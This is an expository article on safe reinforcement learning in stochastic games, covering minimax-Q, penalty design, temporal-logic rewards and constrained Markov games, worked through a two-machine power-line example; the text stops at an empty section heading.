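# Safe reinforcement learning in stochastic games

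## Stochastic games and what it means never to act unsafely

A stochastic game, or Markov game, is a mathematical model of several decision-makers, called agents or players, who act over time while chance affects what happens next. The agents might be robots in a warehouse or cars at a junction. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which an agent learns to act in such a setting through trial and error. It tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and comes to favour the actions that earned more. Some of these trials can do harm, which safe reinforcement learning tries to limit or prevent. Some of its methods guarantee that harm stays low on average, while others guarantee that certain events never happen. Some of these guarantees apply only after learning ends.

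### The model

Shapley (1953) introduced stochastic games in *Stochastic Games*. In his model, two players with opposed interests move among a finite number of positions. At each position, both players independently pick an option, and one pays the other a sum that depends on the two picks. The game then either ends or moves to another position, with probabilities that also depend on the picks. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call this the first general dynamic model of a game.

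Shapley proved that every position $k$ has a value $\Phi^k$, the average winnings that the receiving player can secure from there whatever the other player does. As a German-language review of *Stochastic Games* sets out, the values are the only solution of

$$\Phi^k = \mathrm{val}\Big(a_{ij}^k + \sum_l p_{ij}^{kl}\,\Phi^l\Big),$$

where $a_{ij}^k$ is the payment for picks $i$ and $j$, $p_{ij}^{kl}$ is the chance of moving on to position $l$, and "val" stands for the value of a one-shot game with those payoffs. In effect the long game breaks up into one-shot games, one for each position, whose payoffs already include what the next position is worth. Shapley also assumed some chance of stopping at every step. With that assumption, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics explains in *Stochastic game*, play ends with probability one and the average winnings stay finite.

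The present-day definition allows any number of agents and any mix of interests. Farina (2024), in the lecture notes *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, writes a game for $n$ agents as a tuple $G = (S, A, P, r, \gamma, \mu)$:

- $S$ is a finite set of states.
- $A = A_1 \times \dots \times A_n$ is the set of joint actions. A joint action is the combination of the actions that all agents take at one step.
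- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$.
- $r = (r_1, \dots, r_n)$ holds one reward function per agent. Each $r_i(s,a)$ depends on what everybody does.
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor.
- $\mu$ gives the odds of the starting state.

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35 per cent of the same reward now. One can also read $\gamma$ as the probability that the game continues after the current move, so $1 - \gamma$ corresponds to Shapley's chance of stopping. A game that runs for a fixed number of steps, called its horizon, needs no discount.

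With a single agent the model shrinks to a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning.

### Policies, values and kinds of game

A policy, or strategy, is a rule that gives an agent's action, or its odds for each action, in every state. In the most general case the rule may also use the whole history of play. A policy that looks only at the current state is stationary. The value of a joint policy $\pi$ (one policy per agent) for agent $i$ is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from a given state onwards:

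$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

The superscript matters because an agent's value depends on the other agents' policies as well as its own, so its best policy is defined only once the others' policies are fixed. In a cooperative game, all agents share one reward and can look for the joint policy that maximizes the team's value. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and a policy is usually judged by its value against the opponent policy that is worst for it. In games where the agents' interests partly overlap, the usual target is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Farina's notes include the classic proof that every discounted game with finitely many states, actions and players has such an equilibrium in stationary policies.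 When agents must also satisfy safety constraints, the equilibrium condition considers only policy changes that satisfy those constraints.

Games can also be concurrent or turn-based, a distinction described in *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games*. In a concurrent game, all agents choose at once, and the next state depends on their combined choices. In a turn-based game, each state belongs to one player, and only that player chooses there. This difference matters a lot for safety because an agent that moves second can see what it has to avoid. Simultaneous choice can also make randomness necessary. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, any fixed choice loses to an opponent who predicts it. In games with alternating turns, such as backgammon, some deterministic policy does as well as any random one.

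### Learning, and why it needs exploration

Michael Littman brought the model into reinforcement learning four decades after Shapley. The complaint in Littman (1994), *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, was that the single-agent theory is "solipsistic": it treats every other agent as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. The remedy built on Q-learning, a method in which an agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward will follow if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. After each step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it updates

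$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate that shrinks over time. The agent needs no knowledge of the transition odds, because experience supplies them. Littman's version, minimax-Q, keeps a separate estimate $Q(s,a,o)$ for each action $o$ of the opponent and replaces the maximum by the best result that the agent can secure against the worst $o$.

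In a toy soccer game on a four-by-five grid, a policy that ordinary Q-learning had trained against a random opponent won 99.4 per cent of its games against random play. Littman then froze that policy and trained a challenger solely to beat it, and the frozen policy won none of 5,500 games. Two minimax-Q policies tested the same way won 35.0 and 37.5 per cent, just short of the break-even score that theory predicts. A good record against training opponents, whether for winning or for safety, is therefore weak evidence of how a policy will do against new ones.

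Q-learning converges to the right values in a single-agent problem, provided that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The agent therefore has to explore, which means deliberately choosing actions that do not currently look best. Littman's agents picked an action at random on one step in five. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 article in *Communications of the ACM*, names exploration as one reason ordinary reinforcement learning offers no safety guarantee, because the agent has to find out what its actions do and some of them do damage. Penalties for unsafe actions help, but according to the same article, an agent may still choose an unsafe action after it has stopped exploring and acts on its best knowledge.

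### Two machines on one power line

Other agents make all this harder, and a very small game is enough to see how. Two machines draw on the same power line. At each step each machine runs either low or high, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. The team's reward depends on the pair:

| | Machine 2 low | Machine 2 high |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine 1 low** | 3 | 2 |
| **Machine 1 high** | 2 | 4, and the line overloads |

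The numbers come from a counterexample in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023); the machines and the power line were added here as an illustration. In the original, the pair that corresponds to high/high has a safety cost of 1, every other pair has a cost of 0, and the expected cost may not exceed 1/2. This limit would be too loose for a real factory, since it lets the line overload half the time, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

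Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that machines 1 and 2 run high, with each machine deciding independently. The expected reward for one step is then $3 - p - q + 3pq$, and the expected cost is $pq$. If one machine always runs low, switching the other from low to high lowers the reward from 3 to 2. If one machine always runs high, the same switch raises the reward from 2 to 4 and overloads the line. The reward therefore favours the switch only in the second case, where it leads to the one harmful pair of actions.

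Whether "high" is an unsafe action for one machine depends on what the other machine does. Alatur and colleagues call constraints whose value depends on the joint action coupled constraints. They give the example of an intersection, where one has to know what all the cars are doing to tell whether a move causes a collision. In a single-agent problem, each action in each state has a fixed chance of leading to harm, which a learner can estimate by counting. With several learners, that estimate becomes outdated when the others change their behavior. Machine 1 may run high a thousand times without incident because machine 2 always ran low, then overload the line on the next step because machine 2 has learned to run high too.

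Agents that each take precautions separately can stay safe but lose reward. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) describes two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where only the pair (1,1) is unsafe and the team earns most from (1,0). If each agent keeps only the actions that are safe whatever its partner does, both must choose 0, which rules out (1,0). The same rule loses less reward in the power-line game, because low/low is also the best pair that never overloads the line.

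### Three promises about harm

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists several of the many meanings of "safe" in this literature, including acting in line with human desires and being able to return to any state already visited, so that errors stay reversible. An older, simpler meaning is the easiest to express mathematically. People label states as safe or unsafe, and a safe agent never reaches the unsafe ones. Write $U$ for the set of unsafe states. In the power-line game, $U$ could include an added state called "overloaded", which the game enters after high/high. Guarantees about avoiding $U$ come in three strengths.

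The mildest is an expected-cost constraint. The designer chooses a cost function $c$, for instance 1 for each step in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, and a limit $d$, and requires

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the standard formulation. It limits the average over many runs, so a single run may exceed the limit by any amount. Suppose the power line overloads an average of 0.5 times in a ten-step run. That average could come from a 5 per cent chance of overload at every step, in which case about 40 per cent of runs contain an overload. It could also come from the line overloading at all ten steps in one run out of twenty and never in the others.

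*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows with a small example how damage can vary between runs when only its average is limited. An agent has two actions: "left" brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and "right" ends both. Under a hard limit of 5 units of damage per run, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every run ends with exactly 5. Under a limit of 5 on *expected* damage, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. The average reward and damage are the same as before, but a sixth of the runs now end with no damage and about a third end with more than 5. That may be acceptable if the damage is wear on a bearing, but it is hard to see how it could be if the damage comes from collisions.

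A probability limit addresses the single run directly:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t \le T\big) \le \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted risk and the horizon $T$ is the number of steps for which it holds. The horizon matters because a risk of one in a thousand per step grows to 63 per cent over a thousand steps, and any constant risk per step eventually leads to harm with probability one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends a finite horizon, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

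If the expected *number* of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$, then the probability of any unsafe step is also at most $\delta$, because every run with a violation adds at least 1 to the count. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to turn a probability limit into an average-cost limit that standard algorithms can handle. Each unsafe state costs $1 - \delta/(T+1)$, each safe state costs $-\delta/(T+1)$, and the expected total over the $T+1$ steps must not exceed zero. Without a discount, meeting this cost limit guarantees that the risk is at most $\delta$, but with a discount just below 1 the true risk can slightly exceed $\delta$. The cost limit also rules out some policies that the probability limit allows. If one run in twenty overloads the line ten times and the rest never do, the policy meets a probability limit of 5 per cent, but its expected number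 of overloads is 0.5, ten times the 0.05 that the cost limit allows. The smaller $\delta$ is, the stricter the cost limit becomes.

The strongest promise allows no unsafe state on any possible run:

$$s_t \notin U \quad \text{for every } t \text{ and every run that has non-zero probability under } \pi.$$

Adalat and colleagues use this form: a joint policy satisfies their specification only if every run it can generate does. A specification states precisely what must never, or must always, happen, and they write theirs in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. For the power line it would read "always: not both high". The sizes of the probabilities no longer matter, only whether they are zero. In a finite game, any unsafe state that a run can reach has some positive chance of being reached, so a violation probability of zero is equivalent to no violation on any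 possible run.

Which runs count as possible depends on what the agent may assume about the other players. If both machines follow known policies, only those policies' runs count. If machine 1 knows nothing about machine 2, it must assume a worst-case opponent, one that always chooses whatever most endangers machine 1. An action can then be unsafe long before anything goes wrong. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a delivery drone on a grid with a south-west wind. From one cell the drone can steer north or east, and either way the wind can push it into a building. The cell itself is harmless, but a drone that enters it can no longer be sure of avoiding a collision. An action is unsafe if it gives up this assurance. The safe set consists of the states from which an agent can avoid unsafe states forever, whatever the other players do and whatever happens by chance.

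Such a guarantee is not always possible. The same article points out that a drone may be unable to rule out a collision with other aircraft that fly erratically enough. In that case, no policy meets the guarantee, and the designer has to settle for a probability of safety. The guarantee also covers only the events included in the model, so it does not cover a gust of wind that the model leaves out.

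### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

Each of these promises can apply either to the final policy $\pi_K$ alone or to every policy in the sequence $\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ that a learning algorithm produces, including the random exploratory moves made during learning. People normally deploy only $\pi_K$. Kushwaha and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning by constraints that hold in both training and deployment, but many methods under that name approach their constraint limit only as training goes on. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires the constraints to hold with probability one even in training.

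The difference between learning a safe policy and acting safely while learning it matters a great deal on real equipment, but hardly at all in a simulator, where an overload does no damage. Suppose both machines already run low by default but explore by choosing at random on one step in five, as Littman's soccer players did. Each then runs high on a tenth of its steps, and both run high together on about one step in a hundred. A thousand steps of training therefore cause about ten overloads, although the policy the machines are converging to never causes any.

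A guarantee of no violations during learning also conflicts with the condition under which Q-learning converges. The convergence theorem requires the learner to try every action in every state repeatedly, but the guarantee rules out trying some of them even once. The missing information has to come from another source. This may be a model of which moves can lead to which states, from which the safe set can be computed in advance, or an initial policy known to be safe, from which the learner explores in small steps. A penalty for overloads requires neither, only a signal when an overload happens, so the learner receives the penalty only after the line has overloaded.

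## Learning with every action left open

The simplest way to teach an agent to act safely is to let it take any action and lower its reward when something goes wrong. Most work of this kind in two-player games builds on Littman's minimax-Q.

### Minimax-Q step by step

Minimax-Q applies to two-player zero-sum games. The agent sees the state, both players' actions and its own reward. It keeps a table $Q(s,a,o)$ with an entry for each state, own action and opponent's action, a value $V(s)$ for each state, and a policy $\pi(s,\cdot)$ that gives the odds of its actions. Littman specifies the algorithm as follows:

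1. Set every entry of $Q$ and $V$ to 1, give all actions equal odds, and set the learning rate $\alpha$ to 1.
2. In state $s$, pick an action at random with a fixed probability. Otherwise draw one from $\pi(s,\cdot)$.
3. After seeing the opponent's action $o$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, update the table:
$$Q(s,a,o) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,o) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma V(s')\big).$$
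4. Treat the entries for state $s$ as the payoffs of a one-shot game and solve it:
$$V(s) = \max_{\pi(s,\cdot)}\ \min_{o}\ \sum_a \pi(s,a)\,Q(s,a,o).$$
5. Multiply $\alpha$ by a number slightly below 1 and return to step 2.

Step 4 solves Shapley's one-shot game with learned estimates in place of known payoffs. Linear programming finds the largest number $v$, and the probabilities $\pi(s,\cdot)$, for which the agent's expected payoff is at least $v$ against every action of the opponent. For rock, paper, scissors, the solution is to play each action with probability one third, which gives a value of 0. If the players take turns, the agent can take a maximum or minimum over actions instead of solving a linear programme.

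To illustrate the solution with the power line, let machine 1 be the agent and machine 2 an opponent that tries to minimise machine 1's reward. If machine 1 runs high with probability $p$, it expects $3-p$ when machine 2 runs low and $2+2p$ when machine 2 runs high. Machine 1 maximises the smaller of these by choosing $p = 1/3$, where both equal 8/3. Always running low or always running high guarantees only 2.

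Littman calls such a policy "safe" because it does as well as possible against the worst opponent, but "safe" here concerns only reward. If machine 2 always runs high, this policy overloads the line on a third of all plays, and machine 1 is still rewarded for those plays, since it receives 4 whenever both machines run high.

### When it converges

Littman had no proof in 1994 that minimax-Q converges (*A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*). Littman and Szepesvári proved it in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (1996). The proof requires finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1 and rewards of finite variance. For every combination of state and joint action, the learning rates must also add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The infinite sum lets the agent correct any early error, and the finite sum of squares lets the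 noise average out. The schedule in step 5 does not quite qualify, because its rates have a finite sum. Littman multiplied the rate by 0.9999954 at every step, so the rates never add up to more than about 217,000. The theorem therefore covers minimax-Q with a rate that shrinks more slowly, but it applies only approximately to the soccer experiments.

As with Q-learning, the agent must also keep exploring forever, and here it must cover every joint action in every state, including high/high on the power line. Littman points out in his retrospective that an uncooperative opponent can prevent this by confining play to a small part of the game, and the agent may then do very badly elsewhere. He considers the guarantees of a later algorithm, R-Max, much better. R-Max builds an approximate model of the game and assumes the maximum reward wherever it has little data, which draws it towards unfamiliar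 states. It acts near-optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps. This optimism is awkward for safety, because an agent that has never overloaded the line initially assumes that doing so will earn the maximum reward.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the designer subtracts a penalty $C$ from the reward whenever both machines run high, so that the reward for high/high is $4-C$. The reward for low/low is 3, so a team that picks the best pair chooses low/low if $C$ exceeds 1. If $C$ is below 1, the team still chooses high/high and deliberately overloads the line.

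A penalty just above 1 may still fail if the machines learn separately. At $C = 1.5$, each machine gets 2.5 under high/high, and a machine that switches to low on its own gets only 2. High/high is therefore still a Nash equilibrium, and two learners that have settled there have no incentive to switch. The penalty must exceed 2 to remove this equilibrium.

Against a worst-case opponent, the effect of a moderate penalty is stranger still. Machine 1 expects $3-p$ against low and $2+(2-C)p$ against high, and for $C$ below 2 the two are equal at $p = 1/(3-C)$. As the penalty rises towards 2, the policy with the best guaranteed reward runs high *more* often:

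| Penalty $C$ | Best pair for a team | Is high/high an equilibrium for the team? | Chance that machine 1 runs high against a worst-case opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | high/high | yes | 1/3 |
| 1.5 | low/low | yes | 2/3 |
| 2.5 | low/low | no | 0 |

This happens because the penalty makes machine 2's "high" more damaging, while "high" is still machine 1's better reply to it. When the penalty is above 2, "low" is the better reply to both of machine 2's actions, and machine 1 never runs high. A penalty that is too small can therefore be worse than no penalty, and the designer would have to know the payoffs to find this threshold.

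The size of the penalty $C$ has no effect before the machines have learned anything. If both explore by choosing each action with equal probability, the line overloads on a quarter of all plays, whether $C$ is 1.5 or 1,000.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) derived a sufficient penalty for a single agent whose actions have deterministic outcomes. The designer labels the unsafe states. Another state is irrecoverable if every sequence of actions from it leads to an unsafe state, as when a car is too close to a pedestrian to stop. The derivation assumes that an agent in an irrecoverable state reaches an unsafe one within $H^*$ steps. It also changes the game so that an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there forever and receives $-C$ at every step.

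After an action that leads to an unsafe or irrecoverable state, the agent can collect at most the maximum reward $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps and then $-C$ for ever. An agent that stays safe collects at least the minimum reward $r_{\min}$ for ever. Multiplying both totals by $1-\gamma$ shows that the safe choice is always worth more if

$$\big(1-\gamma^{H^*}\big)\,r_{\max} - \gamma^{H^*}\,C \ <\ r_{\min}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad C \ >\ \gamma^{-H^*}\,\big(r_{\max}-r_{\min}\big) - r_{\max}.$$

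With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 0.11 per step is enough if harm follows within 10 steps. The penalty rises to 1.74 for 100 steps and about 151 for 500. Discounting shrinks later harm exponentially, so the penalty has to grow exponentially to offset this.

This argument fails when outcomes are random. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in which a "safe" action may carry a risk of harm just below $p$, while an unsafe one leads to harm within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. Their formula gives a valid penalty only if $q\gamma^{H}$ is larger than $p$, but they also remark that $q$ cannot exceed $p$, which would rule this out. A larger penalty does not help, because it also lowers the value of the "safe" action. The formula could work where every action's risk is either far below or far above $p$, but it does not cover the general stochastic case,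 let alone one with other players.

Even where the result holds, it applies only to the optimal policy, not to the policies the agent follows while learning. The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues aims to foresee harm during learning too, by learning a model and using it to simulate ten steps ahead. On four simulated walking and running robots, it matched or exceeded the rewards of several model-free methods with a fraction of their violations, though some still occurred. Larger penalties reduced violations further but slowed the growth of reward. Other methods adjust the penalty during learning instead of fixing it in advance.

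### Rare accidents and noisy learning

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) examines how large the penalty for an accident must be when cars negotiate with other drivers. Suppose a run ends in an accident with probability $p$ and then earns $-r$, while every other run earns between $-1$ and 1. Accidents then contribute $-pr$ to the average reward. If $pr$ is small, a reckless policy that completes more overtaking manoeuvres can earn a higher average reward than a safe one. To keep the probability of an accident down to $p$, the designer must therefore make $r$ much larger than $1/p$. A penalty that large makes the reward vary widely between runs, so the policy gradient is harder to estimate.

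The total reward $R$ of a run then varies enormously:

$$\mathrm{Var}[R] \ \ge\ pr^2 - \big(pr + (1-p)\big)^2 \ \approx\ pr^2.$$

With a penalty of $r = 1/p$, the variance of the reward is about $1/p$, and it grows with the square of $r$. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider an accident probability of one in a billion. The penalty and the variance must then both exceed a billion, although nearly every run earns between $-1$ and 1. Just estimating the average reward with a standard error of 0.1 would take about a hundred billion runs.

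This matters because many algorithms learn by policy gradient. They sample runs, weight each run by its total reward, and shift the policy towards the actions in the runs that did well, so noise in the totals makes the shifts noisy too. A common remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the usual reward, from each total, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate. They add that a learner has to sample $1/p$ runs on average before it encounters an accident, whatever algorithm it uses.

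This argument applies fully to accidents that stay rare throughout learning, such as a crash that requires an unusual mistake by another driver. It applies less to an overload of the power line, because exploring machines cause overloads constantly and have plenty of examples to learn from. Minimax-Q also avoids part of the problem because it takes the minimum over the opponent's actions. Once the agent has a good estimate of what a dangerous action does, that action counts in full, however rarely the opponent chooses it. Minimax-Q still averages over accidents due to chance.

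Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that safety should not depend on learning at all. In their design, the learned part of the policy sets only goals, such as a target speed and which cars to give way to. A planner that does not learn then picks the car's path under hard constraints, which rule out any path that leaves the road or comes close to where another car is predicted to be at about the same time. Safety therefore depends on the quality of those predictions. They tried the design in a simulated double merge, where cars from both sides have to cross over. Because the simulation used proprietary software, they call the result a demonstration and not a reproducible experiment.

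### Rewards derived from a specification

Choosing penalties by hand can lead to mistakes like the ones in the table above. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives*, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2020) instead compute the rewards from a specification. The controller is the learning agent in a turn-based game against an adversarial environment. It is not given the transition probabilities, or even which moves can lead to which states. The goal is to find the policy with the highest probability of satisfying the specification against a worst-case opponent.

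The method first translates the specification into an automaton, a machine that reads the labels of the states during the game and records what matters for the task. For "never overload the line", the automaton needs only two states, "intact" and "overloaded", and it stays in "overloaded" once it gets there. The learner then plays a product game, in which each state pairs a state of the original game with a state of the automaton. In the simplest case, a run satisfies the specification if it visits some set $B$ of product states infinitely often and another set $C$ only finitely often.

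Bozkurt and colleagues pay a small reward, $1-\gamma_B$, for each visit to $B$ and nothing elsewhere. They also let the discount factor depend on the state. Their experiments used 0.99 in $C$, $\gamma_B = 0.9999$ in $B$ and 0.999999 everywhere else. A run that stays in $B$ for ever collects

$$(1-\gamma_B)(1+\gamma_B+\gamma_B^2+\dots) = 1.$$

A run that alternates between $B$ and $C$ forever fails the specification and earns a total reward of only about 0.01, because every visit to $C$ reduces all later rewards by one per cent. Bozkurt and colleagues proved that the expected total reward approaches the probability of satisfying the specification as the discount factors approach 1 at suitable relative rates. Minimax-Q can then maximise this total as it would for any other reward.

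For the power line, $B$ is the set of product states in which the line is intact, and $C$ is the set in which it has overloaded. A run without an overload earns 1, and a run that overloads the line at step $t$ earns $1-\gamma_B^t$, which is 0.01 at step 100 but 0.63 at step 10,000. If some policy can rule out an overload, these partial rewards do no harm, since only such a policy earns the full 1. If no policy can, the learner may prefer a policy that delays an overload over one that makes it less likely. Discount factors closer to 1 reduce this error but slow down learning.

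If a run can satisfy the specification in several ways, each with its own pair of sets, the controller in the 2020 method has to commit to one pair at a time, and the method guarantees only a lower bound on the probability of success. Bozkurt and colleagues give a three-state game in which every run satisfies the specification but the bound is zero, because the opponent can always keep the run from satisfying whichever pair the controller has chosen.

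*Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2021) closed this gap with a different automaton. It gives each transition a number, called a colour, and a run satisfies the specification if the largest colour that occurs infinitely often is odd. Higher odd colours earn larger rewards, and all higher colours bring heavier discounting. A single parameter $\varepsilon$ sets both, and for every small enough $\varepsilon$ minimax-Q converges to a policy with the best possible worst-case probability of satisfying the specification. The proof shows that such an $\varepsilon$ exists but not how small it must be, which depends on the unknown game. Many colours also make learning very slow. With seven colours and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the discount factor for the lowest colour differs from 1 by only $10^{-14}$. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore start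 with a single colour and add others only when they are needed during play.

### What the case studies found

The 2020 experiments used five-by-five grids. In the first, the robot had to visit two places repeatedly and eventually remain within a safe area, while the opponent could push it sideways with a probability of up to 0.2. After 128,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the robot had learned to use the only pair of places it could move between without the opponent being able to force it out of the safe area. In the second, the robot also had to avoid a pursuer, which raised the number of positions to 625 and the training to 512,000 episodes. The robot learned to stay in its zone until the pursuer entered, since the pursuer risked getting trapped on the way.

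The 2021 experiments added a danger zone that the robot must never enter. Bozkurt and colleagues compared their methods with an earlier one by Hahn and colleagues on three grids. They scored the learned policies with PRISM, which computes probabilities exactly from a known model. The version that adds colours when needed did best overall. On one grid, the version with all colours from the start had not converged after 100 million steps. The earlier method had not converged there after a billion steps, because it gave a reward with a probability of only $10^{-8}$. A shortcut that follows one colour at a time was fastest on that grid but failed on another, where the opponent could exploit the robot's commitment to one colour.

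They also trained a simulated robotic arm to touch two targets repeatedly while avoiding a ball that an adversary had placed. The arm behaved reasonably after about 0.7 million steps and almost optimally after about 1.4 million. This study used neural networks and continuous movements, which the convergence theorem does not cover. The adversary chose among only five random positions for the ball, so the result is little evidence of how the arm would perform with the ball in the worst position within its reach.

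All these scores describe the learned policies, but during training nothing keeps the robot out of the danger zone. In the 2021 grid studies, both players chose at random on half of their moves. Since there were four directions, a robot beside a danger cell tried to step into it at least one time in eight, however much it had learned. The 2020 studies started at the same rate and lowered it to one random move in twenty. In a simulated lane-changing task, *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating a Regret-based Human Lane-Changing* (2019) reports that 8.6 per cent of an unrestricted learner's training epochs ended in a collision.

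### The case for leaving actions open

The main argument for this approach is that it requires little in advance. To compute a safe set, the designer must know at least which moves can lead to which states, and Bozkurt and colleagues consider such a model infeasible for many modern autonomous systems. An agent can learn the model instead, but storing it takes a lot of memory when each action has many possible outcomes. Minimax-Q stores only its tables, and the designer labels the dangerous states.

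Leaving every action open also avoids discarding good policies. Adalat and colleagues' two agents lose their best pair of policies when each takes precautions separately, but they can still find it if they learn from a large enough penalty instead. A restriction based on a cautious or mistaken model might remove the best policy without anyone noticing, whereas an unrestricted learner can discover that an action is harmless. One can also restrict the game first and then run minimax-Q, but the restriction requires a model.

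The agent can violate safety requirements while it learns, but in a simulator these violations do no harm. The approach more or less requires a simulator anyway, because in the algorithms of Bozkurt and colleagues one program picks the moves of both players. It can therefore make the opponent explore, which nobody can demand of a real adversary. A simulator is also a model, but it is less demanding because the learner only has to sample from it, and nobody has to write out its transition probabilities. The learned policy is then prepared for the worst that the simulated opponent can do. If a real opponent has a move that the simulator lacks, the agent has learned nothing about that move from either the penalty or the specification.

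## Limits on average cost, and why prices alone can fail

A designer can set a limit on average harm and let the learning algorithm adjust the penalty until harm falls to that limit, rather than guess the right penalty in advance. This approach has solid theoretical support for a single agent, but it can fail when several agents choose independently, even in a game as small as the one with two machines on one power line.

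### Constrained Markov games

Eitan Altman and Adam Shwartz defined constrained Markov games in 2000. Each agent $i$ maximises its own expected total reward $V_i(\pi)$, but the joint policy $\pi$ must also keep the expected total cost within a limit, $V_c(\pi) \le d$. A joint policy that meets this limit is called feasible.

Because the cost depends on the joint action, each agent's choices determine which policies the others can use without exceeding the limit. Suppose the limit on the chance of an overload is 1/2. If machine 1 always runs high, machine 2 can run high at most half the time, but if machine 1 runs high only half the time, machine 2 can use any policy.

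The equilibrium condition takes this into account. Write $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except agent $i$. A feasible joint policy $\pi^*$ is an $\varepsilon$-approximate constrained Nash equilibrium if

$$V_i(\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i}) \ \le\ V_i(\pi^*) + \varepsilon$$

for every agent $i$ and every policy $\pi_i$ that keeps the joint policy feasible. Altman and Shwartz also gave sufficient conditions for an exact equilibrium to exist, as Jordan, Barakat and He (2024) note in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*.

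The power-line game has infinitely many such equilibria. As before, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the machines run high. Any $p$ and $q$ with $pq = 1/2$ form an equilibrium, because either machine would gain by running high more often but would break the limit by doing so. Low/low is also an equilibrium, and it never overloads the line, while the others overload it half the time. We can therefore tell little about how safe a joint policy is from knowing that it is an equilibrium.

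Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022) report in *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game* that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete in general, which means researchers believe no efficient general algorithm exists. Most work with guarantees therefore restricts the kind of game.

### Games with a potential function

Alatur and colleagues study constrained Markov potential games. In a potential game, a single function $\Phi$ of the joint policy tracks every agent's incentives. If two joint policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ differ only in what agent $i$ does, then

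$$V_i(\pi') - V_i(\pi) \ =\ \Phi(\pi') - \Phi(\pi).$$

Whenever one agent gains by changing its policy, $\Phi$ rises by exactly the same amount. In a cooperative game, $\Phi$ is the team's expected reward. Agents with different interests can have a potential too. If machine 1 also paid 0.5 for its own electricity each time it ran high, the team's reward minus $0.5p$ would be a potential, because machine 2 cannot affect the extra term. Traffic congestion is the classic larger example. The agents usually do not know $\Phi$, but many proofs require only that it exists.

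One such proof shows that any feasible joint policy that maximises $\Phi$ is a constrained Nash equilibrium. If an agent could gain by switching to another feasible policy, the switch would raise $\Phi$ above its maximum, which is impossible. We can therefore find an equilibrium by maximising a single function under a constraint, and the standard tool for that is a Lagrange multiplier.

### Why a price works for one agent

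A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is a price per unit of cost. For a single agent with reward $V$, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(d - V_c(\pi)\big).$$

At a fixed price, maximising $L$ is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward at each step is $r - \lambda c$. After each round of learning, the algorithm changes the price in proportion to $V_c(\pi) - d$. The price rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below, but never goes below zero.

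This procedure searches for the price that minimizes the maximum of $L$. This lowest maximum is $D^*$, and the best reward of any feasible policy is $P^*$. $D^*$ is never smaller than $P^*$, because at any price a feasible policy's Lagrangian is at least its reward. The difference $D^* - P^*$ is the duality gap.

In a finite single-agent problem, the duality gap is zero. Kushwaha and colleagues explain this by describing a policy by the discounted frequency $x(s,a)$ with which it takes each action in each state. Total reward is then $\sum x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ and total cost is $\sum x(s,a)\,c(s,a)$, so both are linear in $x$. The achievable frequencies form a convex set, so the agent can blend any two policies and get the matching average of their rewards and costs. Finding the best feasible policy is therefore a linear programme, which has no duality gap.

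Blending policies matters because several can be equally good at the right price, and some of these may exceed the cost limit. A single-agent method can average the policies from many rounds into one that meets the limit, but several agents acting independently cannot always do this.

### The two machines and their duality gap

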